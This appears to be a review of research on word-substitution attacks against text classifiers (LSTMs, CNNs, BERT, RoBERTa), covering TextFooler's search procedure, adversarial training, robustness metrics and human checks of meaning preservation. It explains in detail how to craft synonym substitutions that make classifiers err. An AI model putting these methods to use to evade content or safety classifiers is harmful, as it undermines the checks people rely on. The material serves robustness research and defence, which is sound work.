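# Effect of pretraining and model scale on robustness to word-substitution attacks

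## Word-substitution attacks, the classifiers compared, and adversarial training

A text classifier assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for film reviews, or spam or not spam for emails. A word-substitution attack searches for near-synonyms that make the classifier change a correct answer when they replace single words in the text. A human reader should still give the altered text its original label, so the new answer counts as an error. Other attacks on text include misspellings and paraphrases of whole sentences. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* that a spelling checker easily repairs altered letters. It does not correct a well-chosen synonym, because the word is spelled correctly.

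Research on word-substitution attacks grew rapidly around 2018, when the usual target was a small neural network trained for one task. Most classifiers are now pretrained on large amounts of general text before they learn the task. The pretrained models have also grown, from about a hundred million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to many billions. If this growth doesn't make them robust, even the largest classifier still needs adversarial training, in which the model trains on inputs altered to raise its error so that it learns to resist such alterations.

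### The attack

Take a text X of L words, x₁ to x_L, with the correct label y, and a classifier f that gets it right. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, attach to each word a substitution set S(xᵢ): the words an attacker may put in its place, including the word itself. The attacker may change at most R of the L words. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, add a limit on how far the altered text as a whole may drift from the original. The attack succeeds if the attacker finds a text X′ that meets four conditions:

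$$x'_i \in S(x_i)\ \text{for every } i, \qquad \#\{i : x'_i \neq x_i\} \le R, \qquad \mathrm{Sim}(X, X') \ge \varepsilon_{\min}, \qquad f(X') \neq y$$

Sim is usually the cosine similarity between the vectors that a separate sentence encoder computes for the two texts. It is close to 1 for texts of similar meaning, and Li and colleagues require a value of at least 0.84.

Word-substitution attacks depend heavily on the source of their substitution sets. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) surveys the options. A thesaurus lists synonyms but ignores the sense in which the text uses the word. Nearest neighbours among word vectors are easy to compute, but they include opposites such as "fast" and "slow", so attackers usually use "counter-fitted" vectors, which are adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. A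 language model can propose words that fit the context, but this takes more computation. None of these methods guarantees that the meaning survives, a problem raised in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022).

Attackers also differ in their access to the model. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, while a white-box attacker also uses its weights and gradients.

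### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gives the positive review "A slow film with a great cast" a 0.81 probability of being positive. Four of the review's seven words have substitutes. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

| Word | Replacement | Probability of "positive" after this one change |
|---|---|---|
| slow | gradual | 0.79 |
| slow | unhurried | 0.84 |
| film | movie | 0.74 |
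| film | picture | 0.80 |
| great | terrific | 0.78 |
| great | fine | 0.62 |
| cast | ensemble | 0.77 |

No single change brings the probability below 0.5. A greedy attacker keeps the most damaging one, "fine", and then tries substitutes for the remaining words. In the second round, "movie" lowers the probability the most, to 0.53. In the third, "ensemble" lowers it to 0.46, and the classifier labels "A slow movie with a fine ensemble" negative. If the sentence encoder gives a similarity of 0.91 to the original, the text is above the minimum of 0.84 and the attack succeeds.

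The four substitution sets have 3, 3, 3 and 2 members, counting the original words, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 possible texts, 53 of them altered. The attacker tried 15. Suppose that only three of the 53 fool the classifier, and that these are the texts that combine "movie", "fine" and "ensemble", with "slow" either kept or replaced. An attacker who drew altered texts at random would then find one about once in 18 draws. Since all three contain at least three changes, the same classifier would count as perfectly robust on this review under a limit of R = 2. A robustness figure therefore applies only to one attack with one set of limits, and comparing it with a figure from another is not very informative.

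The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of replaceable words. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) counts (M + 1)^N − 1 altered texts for N replaceable words with M substitutes each. Five substitutes for each of 20 words give about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ texts. For film reviews from IMDB, a standard test set, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of 10³¹ combinations and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. Capping the number of changes reduces the count a good deal, but a 215-word review with five substitutes for each word still allows about 204 million texts with exactly three changes.

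So attackers use approximate searches, such as the greedy search above or a genetic algorithm that combines the best texts found so far to produce better ones. If such a search fails, that is only weak evidence that the classifier is robust, because a better search might have succeeded.

The search also distinguishes an attack from ordinary noise. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, fooled BERT, a pretrained model, on more than 89.7% of IMDB reviews by changing 4.5 words on average. Yet for more than 90% of the reviews, a random combination of substitutes left the answer correct with a probability above 0.9. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Word Level Robustness Enhancement*, ran a similar check on BERT and on a much smaller network without BERT's pretraining, allowing changes to a quarter of the words. The two models differed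 little in their robustness to random synonyms. More than two thirds of the altered texts kept the right label for 97.61% of IMDB reviews with BERT and 96.94% with the smaller network.

### Three groups of classifier

That smaller network was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory of what it has read. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) reads in both directions. A CNN (convolutional neural network) instead applies filters to windows of a few neighbouring words. Both kinds of network first look up a vector for each word, commonly a 300-number vector from GloVe, a published collection computed from how often words appear near each other in a large body of text. Jia and colleagues, for example, keep the GloVe vectors fixed and train only the layers above them.

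BERT and its successor RoBERTa are encoders, models that turn a text into vectors. Both use the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and their pretraining consists largely of filling in words hidden from ordinary text. For a new task, developers add a classification head, an output layer that starts from random values and learns to predict the class from the vectors. They then continue training on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. Standard fine-tuning uses only unaltered examples and no defence against attacks. The version of BERT that Huang and colleagues used has 12 layers and 110 million parameters.

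The third group is large language models. These are also Transformers, mostly much bigger ones, and are usually pretrained to predict the next word. Developers can fine-tune them as they would an encoder, or skip fine-tuning and prompt the model by describing the task, supplying the text and reading the class from the reply. Prompting changes no weights, so there is no training on the task during which developers could build in a defence.

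The LSTMs and CNNs have a limited form of pretraining, because they use GloVe vectors. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that GloVe was trained on roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), against about 3 billion for BERT. But GloVe vectors don't take context into account. "Fine" has the same vector whether it describes a cast or means a parking penalty, and the layers above the vectors learn only from the labelled examples. An LSTM and BERT therefore differ in the kind of pretraining, the design of the network and its size, and only comparisons within one family of models can separate the effects of these differences.

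### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss, a measure of error, as small as possible on the training texts. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each text by the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\hat{x} \in B(x)} \mathcal{L}(\theta, \hat{x}, y) \right]$$

Here B(x) is the set of permitted alterations of the text x. The inner maximum is the attacker's search, and the outer minimum adjusts the model to withstand the result. With 10³¹ candidates for a single review, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, let alone at every training step. Existing methods differ mainly in what they compute instead.

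The most direct form of adversarial training runs an attack and adds the altered texts to the training data. Wang and colleagues argue that these texts help most when the attack targets the current model throughout training, which older attacks were too slow to do. Their gradient-based attack runs about 20 times faster.

Other methods keep the words unchanged and shift their vectors by a small amount δ, with length at most ε, in the direction that raises the loss. This is fast because gradients give that direction, but the shifted vector seldom corresponds to an actual word.

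Region-based methods train on perturbations that are closer to the substitutions an attacker can make. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, train on points from the convex hull of a word and its synonyms, the set of all weighted averages of their vectors. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, justify this choice geometrically. The hull is the smallest convex region that contains the word and all its synonyms. A ball of fixed radius around the word fits the synonyms' positions poorly, and a box with sides parallel to the axes contains them all but also includes a lot of empty space, which grows with each added dimension.

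Certified methods use bounds instead of examples. Jia and colleagues accept the box around each word's substitutes because it is easy to calculate with. They work out, layer by layer, the range of values the network can produce for any point inside the box, and train the model to lower the resulting upper limit on the loss. If even the worst value in the range gives the right label, no combination from the substitution sets can change the answer. Ye and colleagues get a statistical guarantee by classifying many randomly substituted copies of a text and pooling the answers. Their method needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for BERT. Both guarantees cover only the synonyms on the defender's list, and an attacker can use other words.

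### Measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that it still classifies correctly after the attacker has searched for a change. Attack success rate is the share of the texts classified correctly at first that the attack turns into errors. On the same set of texts, the three are tied together:

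$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

Accuracy under attack and attack success rate can rank models differently, because success rate is calculated only over the texts each model classified correctly before the attack. Suppose model A classifies 95 of 100 texts correctly before the attack and 38 under it, while model B classifies 80 and 36. A has the higher accuracy under attack, 38% against 36%. But the attack succeeded on 57 of A's 95 correctly classified texts (60%) and 44 of B's 80 (55%), so B looks more robust by success rate.

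A defence can hold an attack to a lower success rate than another defence does and still leave the classifier less accurate under attack. Huang and colleagues compared defences for a BiLSTM on SNLI, a test set in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The same attack had a success rate of 19.66% against the random-substitution defence of Ye and colleagues and 22.22% against a new defence that Huang and colleagues proposed. Accuracy under attack, however, was 47.0% with the older defence and 59.5% with the new one. The older defence had cut clean accuracy to 56.60%, compared with 80.27% for the new one, so the attack had fewer correct answers to overturn.

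Definitions also vary. *S-GBT* (2026), which presents a certified defence for BiLSTMs and CNNs, uses the name "accuracy under attack" but counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. By that definition, model A would score 40% and model B 45%.

### Two expectations

Many people expected pretraining to improve robustness because a model that has processed billions of words should give "film" and "movie" nearly the same vector, and a classifier built on such vectors should then give nearly the same output for either word. Hendrycks and colleagues found early, indirect support for this by training models on one sort of text and testing them on another, such as short expert reviews and long amateur ones. On a sentence-similarity task, an LSTM's performance fell by over 35%, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. However, the test texts were not chosen to defeat the model,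 and the study deliberately set adversarial examples aside. It also gave little evidence that larger models are more robust, since larger versions of BERT lost as much on unfamiliar text as smaller ones, and more varied pretraining data seemed to matter more.

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) hold a more guarded version of this view in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* They say that pretraining captures robust features of language, but that the model loses some of them during fine-tuning, and that synonyms alone can easily fool a BERT classifier.

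The opposing view is that a model trained only on unaltered examples keeps exploitable cues, whatever its size. If "movie" appears more often in the negative reviews of a training set, a classifier that relies on the word gains a little accuracy, and standard fine-tuning does nothing to discourage this. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warned that pretrained Transformers can rely heavily on such spurious cues. Researchers who build defences have mostly worked from this premise. Jia and colleagues argued that even adding altered examples to the training data cannot cover the many possible combinations of substitutions, so training has to address the worst case directly. Li and colleagues compared defences and concluded that adversarial training remained the most effective.

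Robustness depends in large part on how close together the model represents synonyms. Suppose a classifier's score for the right class leads by 4 points, and the most damaging synonym at any position reduces that lead by 0.5. If the effects simply add up, an attacker needs eight changes to close the gap. Better pretraining that halves the damage per word raises this to 16, but a long review easily has room for that many. The attacker searches for substitutions that all reduce the lead, whereas random ones partly cancel out. Pretraining could therefore make a model more stable under random noise and harder to attack without making it safe.

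The results of Huang and colleagues are a first check on both expectations. They attacked a BiLSTM using GloVe vectors and a BERT model with TextFooler, a greedy black-box attack, and with SemPSO, which steers a population of altered texts towards the most damaging ones. MR is a set of film reviews of about 20 words each. The figures are accuracy under attack in per cent and are comparable only within a row.

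| Test set and attack | BiLSTM, no defence | BiLSTM, adversarial training | BERT, no defence | BERT, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, TextFooler | 25.0 | 27.0 | 47.0 | 58.0 |
| MR, SemPSO | 15.0 | 14.0 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 13.0 | 25.5 | 16.5 | 58.0 |
| IMDB, SemPSO | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 41.0 |
| SNLI, TextFooler | 22.5 | 20.0 | 26.0 | 39.5 |
| SNLI, SemPSO | 39.5 | 31.5 | 25.0 | 38.5 |

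Without a defence, BERT does better than the BiLSTM in five of the six rows, but on the long IMDB reviews its lead is small and both models are close to useless. The exception is SNLI under SemPSO, where the BiLSTM is well ahead. Adversarial training helps the BiLSTM little and BERT a lot in most rows, which neither expectation quite predicts. Pretraining may help mainly when a model also trains against attacks, but this table is not enough to conclude that, because adversarial training served only as a baseline for the paper's own defence, and methods designed around synonym sets have improved the robustness of LSTMs much more.

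## TextFooler against a CNN, an LSTM and BERT

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, one of the two attacks in the table above, and tested it on a CNN, an LSTM and BERT trained on the same data. Almost nobody had attacked BERT as a text classifier at the time. BERT was more robust than the two smaller networks on every classification task, but the attack still made it misclassify most of the examples it had originally classified correctly.

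### How the attack works

The attacker in the earlier worked example tried substitutes for every remaining word in each round. TextFooler, which needs only the classifier's predicted probabilities, saves most of that work by fixing the order of the words at the start. The attacker deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct class falls. If F_Y(X) is the probability of the correct class Y for the text X, and X∖wᵢ is the text without its i-th word, the importance of that word is

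$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X \setminus w_i)$$

If the deletion alone changes the answer to another class Ȳ, the attacker adds the rise in the probability of that class:

$$I_{w_i} = \big[F_Y(X) - F_Y(X \setminus w_i)\big] + \big[F_{\bar Y}(X \setminus w_i) - F_{\bar Y}(X)\big]$$

In the earlier example, "A slow film with a great cast" has a 0.81 probability of being positive. Suppose deleting "cast" lowers this to 0.70 and deleting "great" lowers it to 0.45 (both numbers are invented). "Cast" then has an importance of 0.11. Deleting "great" changes the answer to negative, so its importance is the 0.36 fall in the positive probability plus the 0.36 rise in the negative probability, or 0.72. The attacker therefore starts with "great". TextFooler leaves stop words such as "the" and "when" out of the ranking because replacing them would damage the grammar.

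The attacker then goes down the ranking and does the following for each word:

1. Collect the 50 nearest words in the counter-fitted vectors, keeping those with a cosine similarity to the original word of at least 0.7.
2. Discard candidates with a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text, and discard it if a sentence encoder gives the new text too low a similarity score.
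4. Send the surviving versions to the classifier. If any of them changes the answer, take the one closest in meaning to the original text and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct class the most, and move on to the next word.

The attack fails if it runs out of words to replace before the model's prediction changes. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text, since the attack needs one query per word for the ranking and at most 50 for each word it tries to replace. It never revises a replacement, so it misses some combinations that would work. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) ran a genetic search under the same constraints and raised the success rate against BERT on the MR film reviews from 91.1% to 95.0%, using about 40 times as many queries.

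The released code is less strict than the paper's description. The developers of TextAttack, a software library that reimplements published attacks, found that the code accepts words with a similarity as low as 0.5, not 0.7. TextAttack's version also lets nouns and verbs replace each other. Its sentence check allows an angle of up to half a radian between the two vectors (a cosine similarity of about 0.88). However, it compares each new version with the previous one, not the original, so small shifts in meaning can add up. The check also covers only a window of 15 words and skips shorter texts.

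### Results on five classification tasks

Jin and colleagues randomly drew 1,000 test texts for each of five tasks. Three tasks were to classify reviews from MR, IMDB and Yelp as positive or negative. The other two were to sort AG News items into four topics and to separate fake news articles from real ones. The CNN had 100 filters for each of three window sizes, and the LSTM was bidirectional with 150 hidden units. Both used 200-dimensional GloVe vectors. BERT was the same 12-layer version that Huang and colleagues attacked.

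The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under attack in per cent, with the attack success rate calculated from them in brackets.

| Task (average words per text) | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (20) | 78.0 → 2.8 (96%) | 80.7 → 3.1 (96%) | 86.0 → 11.5 (87%) |
| AG News (43) | 91.5 → 1.5 (98%) | 91.3 → 3.8 (96%) | 94.2 → 12.5 (87%) |
| Yelp (152) | 93.8 → 1.1 (99%) | 96.0 → 2.1 (98%) | 97.0 → 6.6 (93%) |
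| IMDB (215) | 89.2 → 0.0 (100%) | 89.8 → 0.3 (99.7%) | 90.9 → 13.6 (85%) |
| Fake news (885) | 96.7 → 15.9 (84%) | 94.0 → 16.4 (83%) | 97.8 → 19.3 (80%) |

Under attack, accuracy on IMDB fell to 0% for the CNN, 0.3% for the LSTM and 13.6% for BERT. BERT did clearly better than the other two, but it was still far too inaccurate to be a reliable classifier. All three models did better on fake-news detection. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the task, because the attack easily made the classifier label real articles as fake but seldom made it label fake articles as real.

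BERT also took more effort to attack. On IMDB, TextFooler changed 3.5% of the words for the CNN, 5.1% for the LSTM and 6.1% for BERT (roughly 8, 11 and 13 words per review). It needed 524, 666 and 1,134 queries, respectively. On the other four tasks, BERT took about a third more queries than the LSTM. A service that limits queries would gain some protection from this, though a thousand queries is not many for an automated attacker.

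The attack's success depends heavily on which words it replaces. Jin and colleagues tested this by replacing the same share of words but picking them at random, while still choosing the most damaging substitute for each. BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3% on MR and 80.8% on AG News, compared with 11.5% and 12.5% under the full attack. BERT's answers evidently depend on a few words in each text, and deleting words one by one is enough to find them.

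Texts that fool one model don't necessarily fool another. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the altered IMDB reviews that had fooled the CNN and 87.9% of those that had fooled the LSTM. The attack therefore has to target the model being tested, because BERT would seem almost immune if it were tested only on texts altered to fool an older model.

BERT's lead also depends on the attack. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) uses BERT itself to propose replacements that fit the context. On IMDB, this attack reduced the accuracy of an LSTM from 89.8% to 10.2% and that of BERT-Large, a bigger version of BERT, from 98.2% to 12.4%. The success rates are 89% and 87%, so very little of the lead remains. On Yelp, accuracy under attack was 8.2% for BERT-Large and 1.1% for the LSTM. In the experiments in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), three later word-level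 attacks each substantially reduced the accuracy of a CNN, an LSTM and BERT.

### Entailment

BERT's advantage largely disappeared in deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Jin and colleagues compared it on this task with InferSent and ESIM, two LSTM-based models designed for sentence pairs. MultiNLI is similar to SNLI but includes texts from several genres. The figures below are for MultiNLI's "matched" test set, whose genres also appear in the training data.

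| Test set | InferSent | ESIM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 84.3 → 3.5 (96%) | 86.5 → 5.1 (94%) | 89.4 → 4.0 (96%) |
| MultiNLI, matched | 70.9 → 6.7 (91%) | 77.6 → 7.7 (90%) | 85.1 → 9.6 (89%) |

The attack alters only the second sentence, which averages 8 words in SNLI and 11 in MultiNLI. A single word often determines the answer in such a short sentence, and a near-synonym can change the right answer. Jin and colleagues give the example of "a kid is running", which follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat. If the attack replaces "kid" with "girl", the statement no longer follows, because the kid may be a boy. A model that then changes its answer is right, but the new answer still counts as an error.

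### The paper's human evaluation and retraining

Jin and colleagues had people judge 100 altered MR reviews that targeted the LSTM and 100 altered SNLI sentences that targeted BERT. Two native English speakers completed each task. They gave the altered text the same label as the original in 92% of cases for MR and 85% for SNLI. The average grammar score, on a five-point scale, fell slightly, from 4.22 to 4.01 for MR and from 4.50 to 4.27 for SNLI. The judges also rated whether the original and altered texts were similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0) in meaning, with averages of 0.91 for MR and 0.86 for SNLI.

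By these ratings, most of the attacks are fair, though some of the errors counted against the models are not real errors. The check included no reviews from the attack on BERT, which had to change more words. Other raters have since judged TextFooler's substitutes more harshly. When Morris and colleagues tightened the limits on substitutions to match human judgement, the success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

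Jin and colleagues also ran a small test of adversarial training. They attacked BERT on the MR and SNLI training sets, added the altered texts that had fooled it, with their original labels, and retrained it on the enlarged sets. Accuracy under a new TextFooler attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. The attack also had to change more of the words in each MR review, 21.0% instead of 16.7%.

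Morris and colleagues could not reproduce the gain. They generated 7,382 altered texts from the MR training set, fine-tuned BERT on both the original and altered texts, and attacked it again on 1,000 test reviews. Robustness, averaged over five random seeds, did not change significantly. Jin and colleagues had called their experiment preliminary, so the result of Morris and colleagues deserves more weight. Both teams used a fixed set of altered texts made against the original model, and stronger defences have improved BERT's robustness much more.

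### Architecture, size and pretraining

BERT's lead in classification may not come from pretraining, because BERT also differs from the other two models in architecture and size, and any of the three could produce the gap in the table. Going by their published dimensions, the CNN and the LSTM each have fewer than half a million parameters, not counting their word vectors, while BERT has 110 million.

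Jin and colleagues noticed that models with higher clean accuracy were generally harder to attack. But higher accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because on IMDB, BERT was only 1.1 points ahead of the LSTM before the attack and 13.3 points ahead under it.

Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, tried to separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture. They trained three classifiers on Yelp reviews: a bidirectional LSTM (90.7% clean accuracy), a fine-tuned BERT (93.7%), and a smaller BERT-style Transformer without pretraining (87.3%). They then attacked 100 reviews that all three models had classified correctly, changing one word in each. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

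| Choice of the one word and its replacement | LSTM | Transformer without pretraining | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word, replaced by a synonym from a fixed list | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| The word with the highest attention score, replaced by any word | 62 | 35 | 17 |
| The most influential word, replaced by any word | 79 | 53 | 52 |

Only the top row shows a word-substitution attack as defined here. The other two attacks can use any word in the vocabulary, and one successful change against BERT turned "a nice treat" into "never a nice treat", reversing its meaning. In the top row, the success rate falls from 27% for the LSTM to 15% for the Transformer without pretraining and 6% for BERT, which suggests that architecture and pretraining each contribute to robustness. In the bottom row, nearly all of the improvement comes with the change of architecture.

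The two Transformers differ in size as well as pretraining. Hsieh and colleagues gave the smaller one only three layers because they had too little training data for more, while BERT has 12. The drop from 15% to 6% therefore cannot be attributed to pretraining alone. With only 100 reviews, the drop is about two standard errors if the samples are treated as independent, so its true size is very uncertain. Hsieh and colleagues left the smaller Transformer out of the MultiNLI comparison because it did not reach a satisfactory accuracy. On that dataset, the synonym-list attack succeeded on 63% of texts for the LSTM and 56% for BERT.

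Hsieh and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the Transformer's advantage. In a self-attention layer, the model combines information from all the words in a text. How much word i takes from word j depends on the score

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W^Q (W^K)^{\top} x_j$$

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors of the two words, and W^Q and W^K are matrices that the model learns. Replacing one word shifts its vector by some amount Δx. For every other word i, this changes only one score, by

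$$x_i^{\top} W^Q (W^K)^{\top} \Delta x$$

If the word vectors are spread evenly over a unit sphere in d dimensions and Δx has length at most δ, the average size of the change is at most ‖W^Q‖ ‖W^K‖ δ/√d, which is small if d is large. A recurrent network such as an LSTM passes its memory from word to word, so a replacement affects every later state.

Their measurements also support the claim. Changing one word shifted the LSTM's internal vectors by 83% of their length on average, and BERT's by 56%. But this BERT was pretrained, so the measurement doesn't isolate the effect of self-attention. The bound is also narrower than the claim. It covers only the attention scores in a single layer, leaves out the replaced word's own contribution to the layer's output, and assumes that word vectors are spread evenly, which real ones are not.

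Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, found no such advantage for the Transformer. They used SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, and a genetic attack that replaces words with counter-fitted synonyms. The attack succeeded on 62% of texts for a CNN, 60% for an LSTM, 73% for a three-layer Transformer without pretraining and 41% for BERT. The Transformer did worst, and the comparison with the CNN and LSTM is fairly even because all three had clean accuracy between 81.7% and 82.5%. The models ranked in the same order under BAE, an attack that uses BERT to propose replacements, which succeeded on 71.0% of texts for the CNN, 68.3% for the LSTM, 74.3% for the Transformer and 61.5% for BERT.

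The conflict with Hsieh and colleagues may come from the number of words replaced. Even if self-attention limits the effect of one replaced word, it may not help much against an attacker who can replace several. Zhang and colleagues' Transformer was also very small, with 64 hidden units, and their CNN and LSTM started from GloVe vectors. Either way, architecture alone does not reliably make a classifier harder to attack.

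*Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) tests the effect of pretraining more cleanly. It trains two copies of the same RoBERTa model with the same classification head, one starting from pretrained weights and the other from random weights. The test used 1,000 texts each from AG News and BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about passages. The attacks were TextFooler and TextBugger, which here also replaces whole words but considers only five candidates for each. Both could change at most 30% of the words in AG News and 10% in BoolQ. The figures are percentages of all test texts, averaged over three training runs.

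| Task and starting weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Accuracy under TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, random | 89.5 | 13.4 | 19.4 |
| AG News, pretrained | 94.5 | 42.8 | 61.8 |
| BoolQ, random | 67.0 | 14.8 | 17.5 |
| BoolQ, pretrained | 80.6 | 28.2 | 38.3 |

The models in each pair have the same architecture and size, so the difference comes from pretraining, which cut TextFooler's success rate from 85% to 55% on AG News and from 78% to 65% on BoolQ. The comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of pretraining, because all the models used the same low learning rate, which suits fine-tuning better than training from random weights. The randomly initialised model had also learned little about BoolQ, where guessing would get about half the answers right. Even so, the gains on AG News are too large to dismiss, and they appear under both attacks. TextFooler still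 overturned more than half of the pretrained model's correct answers while changing at most 30% of the words.

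## A human check on whether the substitutes keep the meaning

A successful attack shows a real error only if a reader would still give the altered text its original label. Few of TextFooler's attacks on BERT succeeded after Morris and colleagues tightened its similarity limits. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had people rate single word substitutions from four attacks. They concluded that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks do not preserve the meaning of the text.

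### The four attacks

Hauser and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on AG News and on Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words. The models' clean accuracy was 94.6% and 97.3%, respectively. They attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset. PWWS takes its candidate substitutes from WordNet, a database that lists synonyms for each sense of a word. BERT-Attack and BAE use the words that BERT predicts for a position in the text. The limits below are minimum cosine similarities between word vectors or sentence vectors. The last two columns give attack success rates in per cent.

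| Attack | Source of candidates | Word limit | Sentence limit | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest counter-fitted vectors | 0.5 | 0.878 | 85.0 | 90.5 |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | none | none | 65.0 | 92.2 |
| BERT-Attack | 48 predictions from BERT | none | 0.2, and at most 40% of words changed | 79.4 | 93.5 |
| BAE | 50 predictions from BERT | none | 0.936 | 14.3 | 31.5 |

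Hauser and colleagues ran all four attacks through TextAttack, so TextFooler used the word limit of 0.5 from its released code, not the 0.7 that Jin and colleagues state. TextFooler's sentence limit comes from an error in the same code, which omits a division by π when converting the angle between two sentence vectors into a similarity score. With the division, the same threshold would have allowed angles of up to 90 degrees and ruled out almost nothing.

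### Rating single substitutions

For each attack, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged 100 substitutions as bare word pairs and another 100 with some of the surrounding text. They rated how strongly they agreed that the change preserves the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Hauser and colleagues averaged the ratings of ten workers for each word pair and five for each passage. For their main estimate, they called a substitution valid if its average was above 5 ("somewhat agree").

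In a trial run, many workers agreed that "bad" could replace "good", apparently because both words fit the same sentences. Hauser and colleagues then added a warning to the instructions. Attacks that use BERT's predictions have the same weakness, since "terrible" fits before "cast" as well as "terrific" does.

An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if every substitution is valid. Let q be the share of valid substitutions, p(i) the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words, and N the largest number of changes allowed. Their estimate is

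$$P(\text{valid attack}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\, q^{\,i}$$

The table gives the average ratings and the value of qⁱ for one, two and three changes, using the ratings in context.

| Attack | Average rating, word pair alone | Average rating in context | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
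| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% | 0.09% | 0.003% |

Even TextFooler, the best of the four, gets an average rating below the neutral score of 4. BAE does worst despite requiring the highest similarity between sentence vectors, so a high similarity does not guarantee a similar meaning.

Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks are valid, after accounting for how many words the attacks changed. The estimate is slightly lower for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE.

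### The independence assumption

Multiplying q by itself assumes that whether one substitution is valid doesn't depend on the others in the same text. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true, but expect the real share of valid attacks to be even lower. They think readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes, even if each change is acceptable alone. They also note that all the attacks except PWWS choose the final substitution for its sentence similarity, so the last change tends to be milder than the earlier ones. Such uneven chances make it less likely that every change is valid. For example, two substitutions with a 40% and an 8% chance of being valid are both valid 3.2% of the time, compared with 5.8% if each had the average chance of 24%.

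But this second argument has the opposite effect for attacks that change only one word, because their only substitution is also the final one. These attacks supply most of the valid cases in the formula, so an average over all substitutions probably underestimates how many are valid. Good substitutions may also be concentrated in certain texts. Suppose half the texts contain words with good synonyms, so that 48% of their substitutions are valid, and the other half have no valid substitutions. The average is still 24%, but 11.5% of two-word attacks are valid, twice as many as the formula gives.

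An attack cannot be valid more often than its individual substitutions are, regardless of how those substitutions depend on each other. If substitutions are about equally good in short and long attacks, at most 24% of TextFooler's attacks and 3% of BAE's are valid. The finding that most successful attacks distort the meaning somewhere therefore seems reliable, but the figure of 96% for TextFooler is much less certain.

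To measure BERT's robustness to valid substitutions, researchers have to run the attack again with stricter limits. The attacker stops at the first altered text that changes BERT's answer, and a search restricted to better substitutes might have found another text that also changes it. A 96% share of invalid attacks therefore doesn't mean that BERT would have withstood 96% of the attacks under stricter rules.

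### Stricter limits on similarity

Hauser and colleagues first added TextFooler's word limit of 0.5 to the other three attacks. The table shows the success rates in per cent without and with the limit.

| Attack | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 65.0 → 16.4 | 92.2 → 33.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4 → 20.7 | 93.5 → 49.5 |
| BAE | 14.3 → 0.3 | 31.5 → 0.4 |

A limit of 0.5 is lenient, since most of TextFooler's substitutions meet it and human raters still reject them. Yet it removes about three quarters of the successful PWWS and BERT-Attack attacks on AG News. Most of those attacks depended on words that are far from the original in the counter-fitted vectors.

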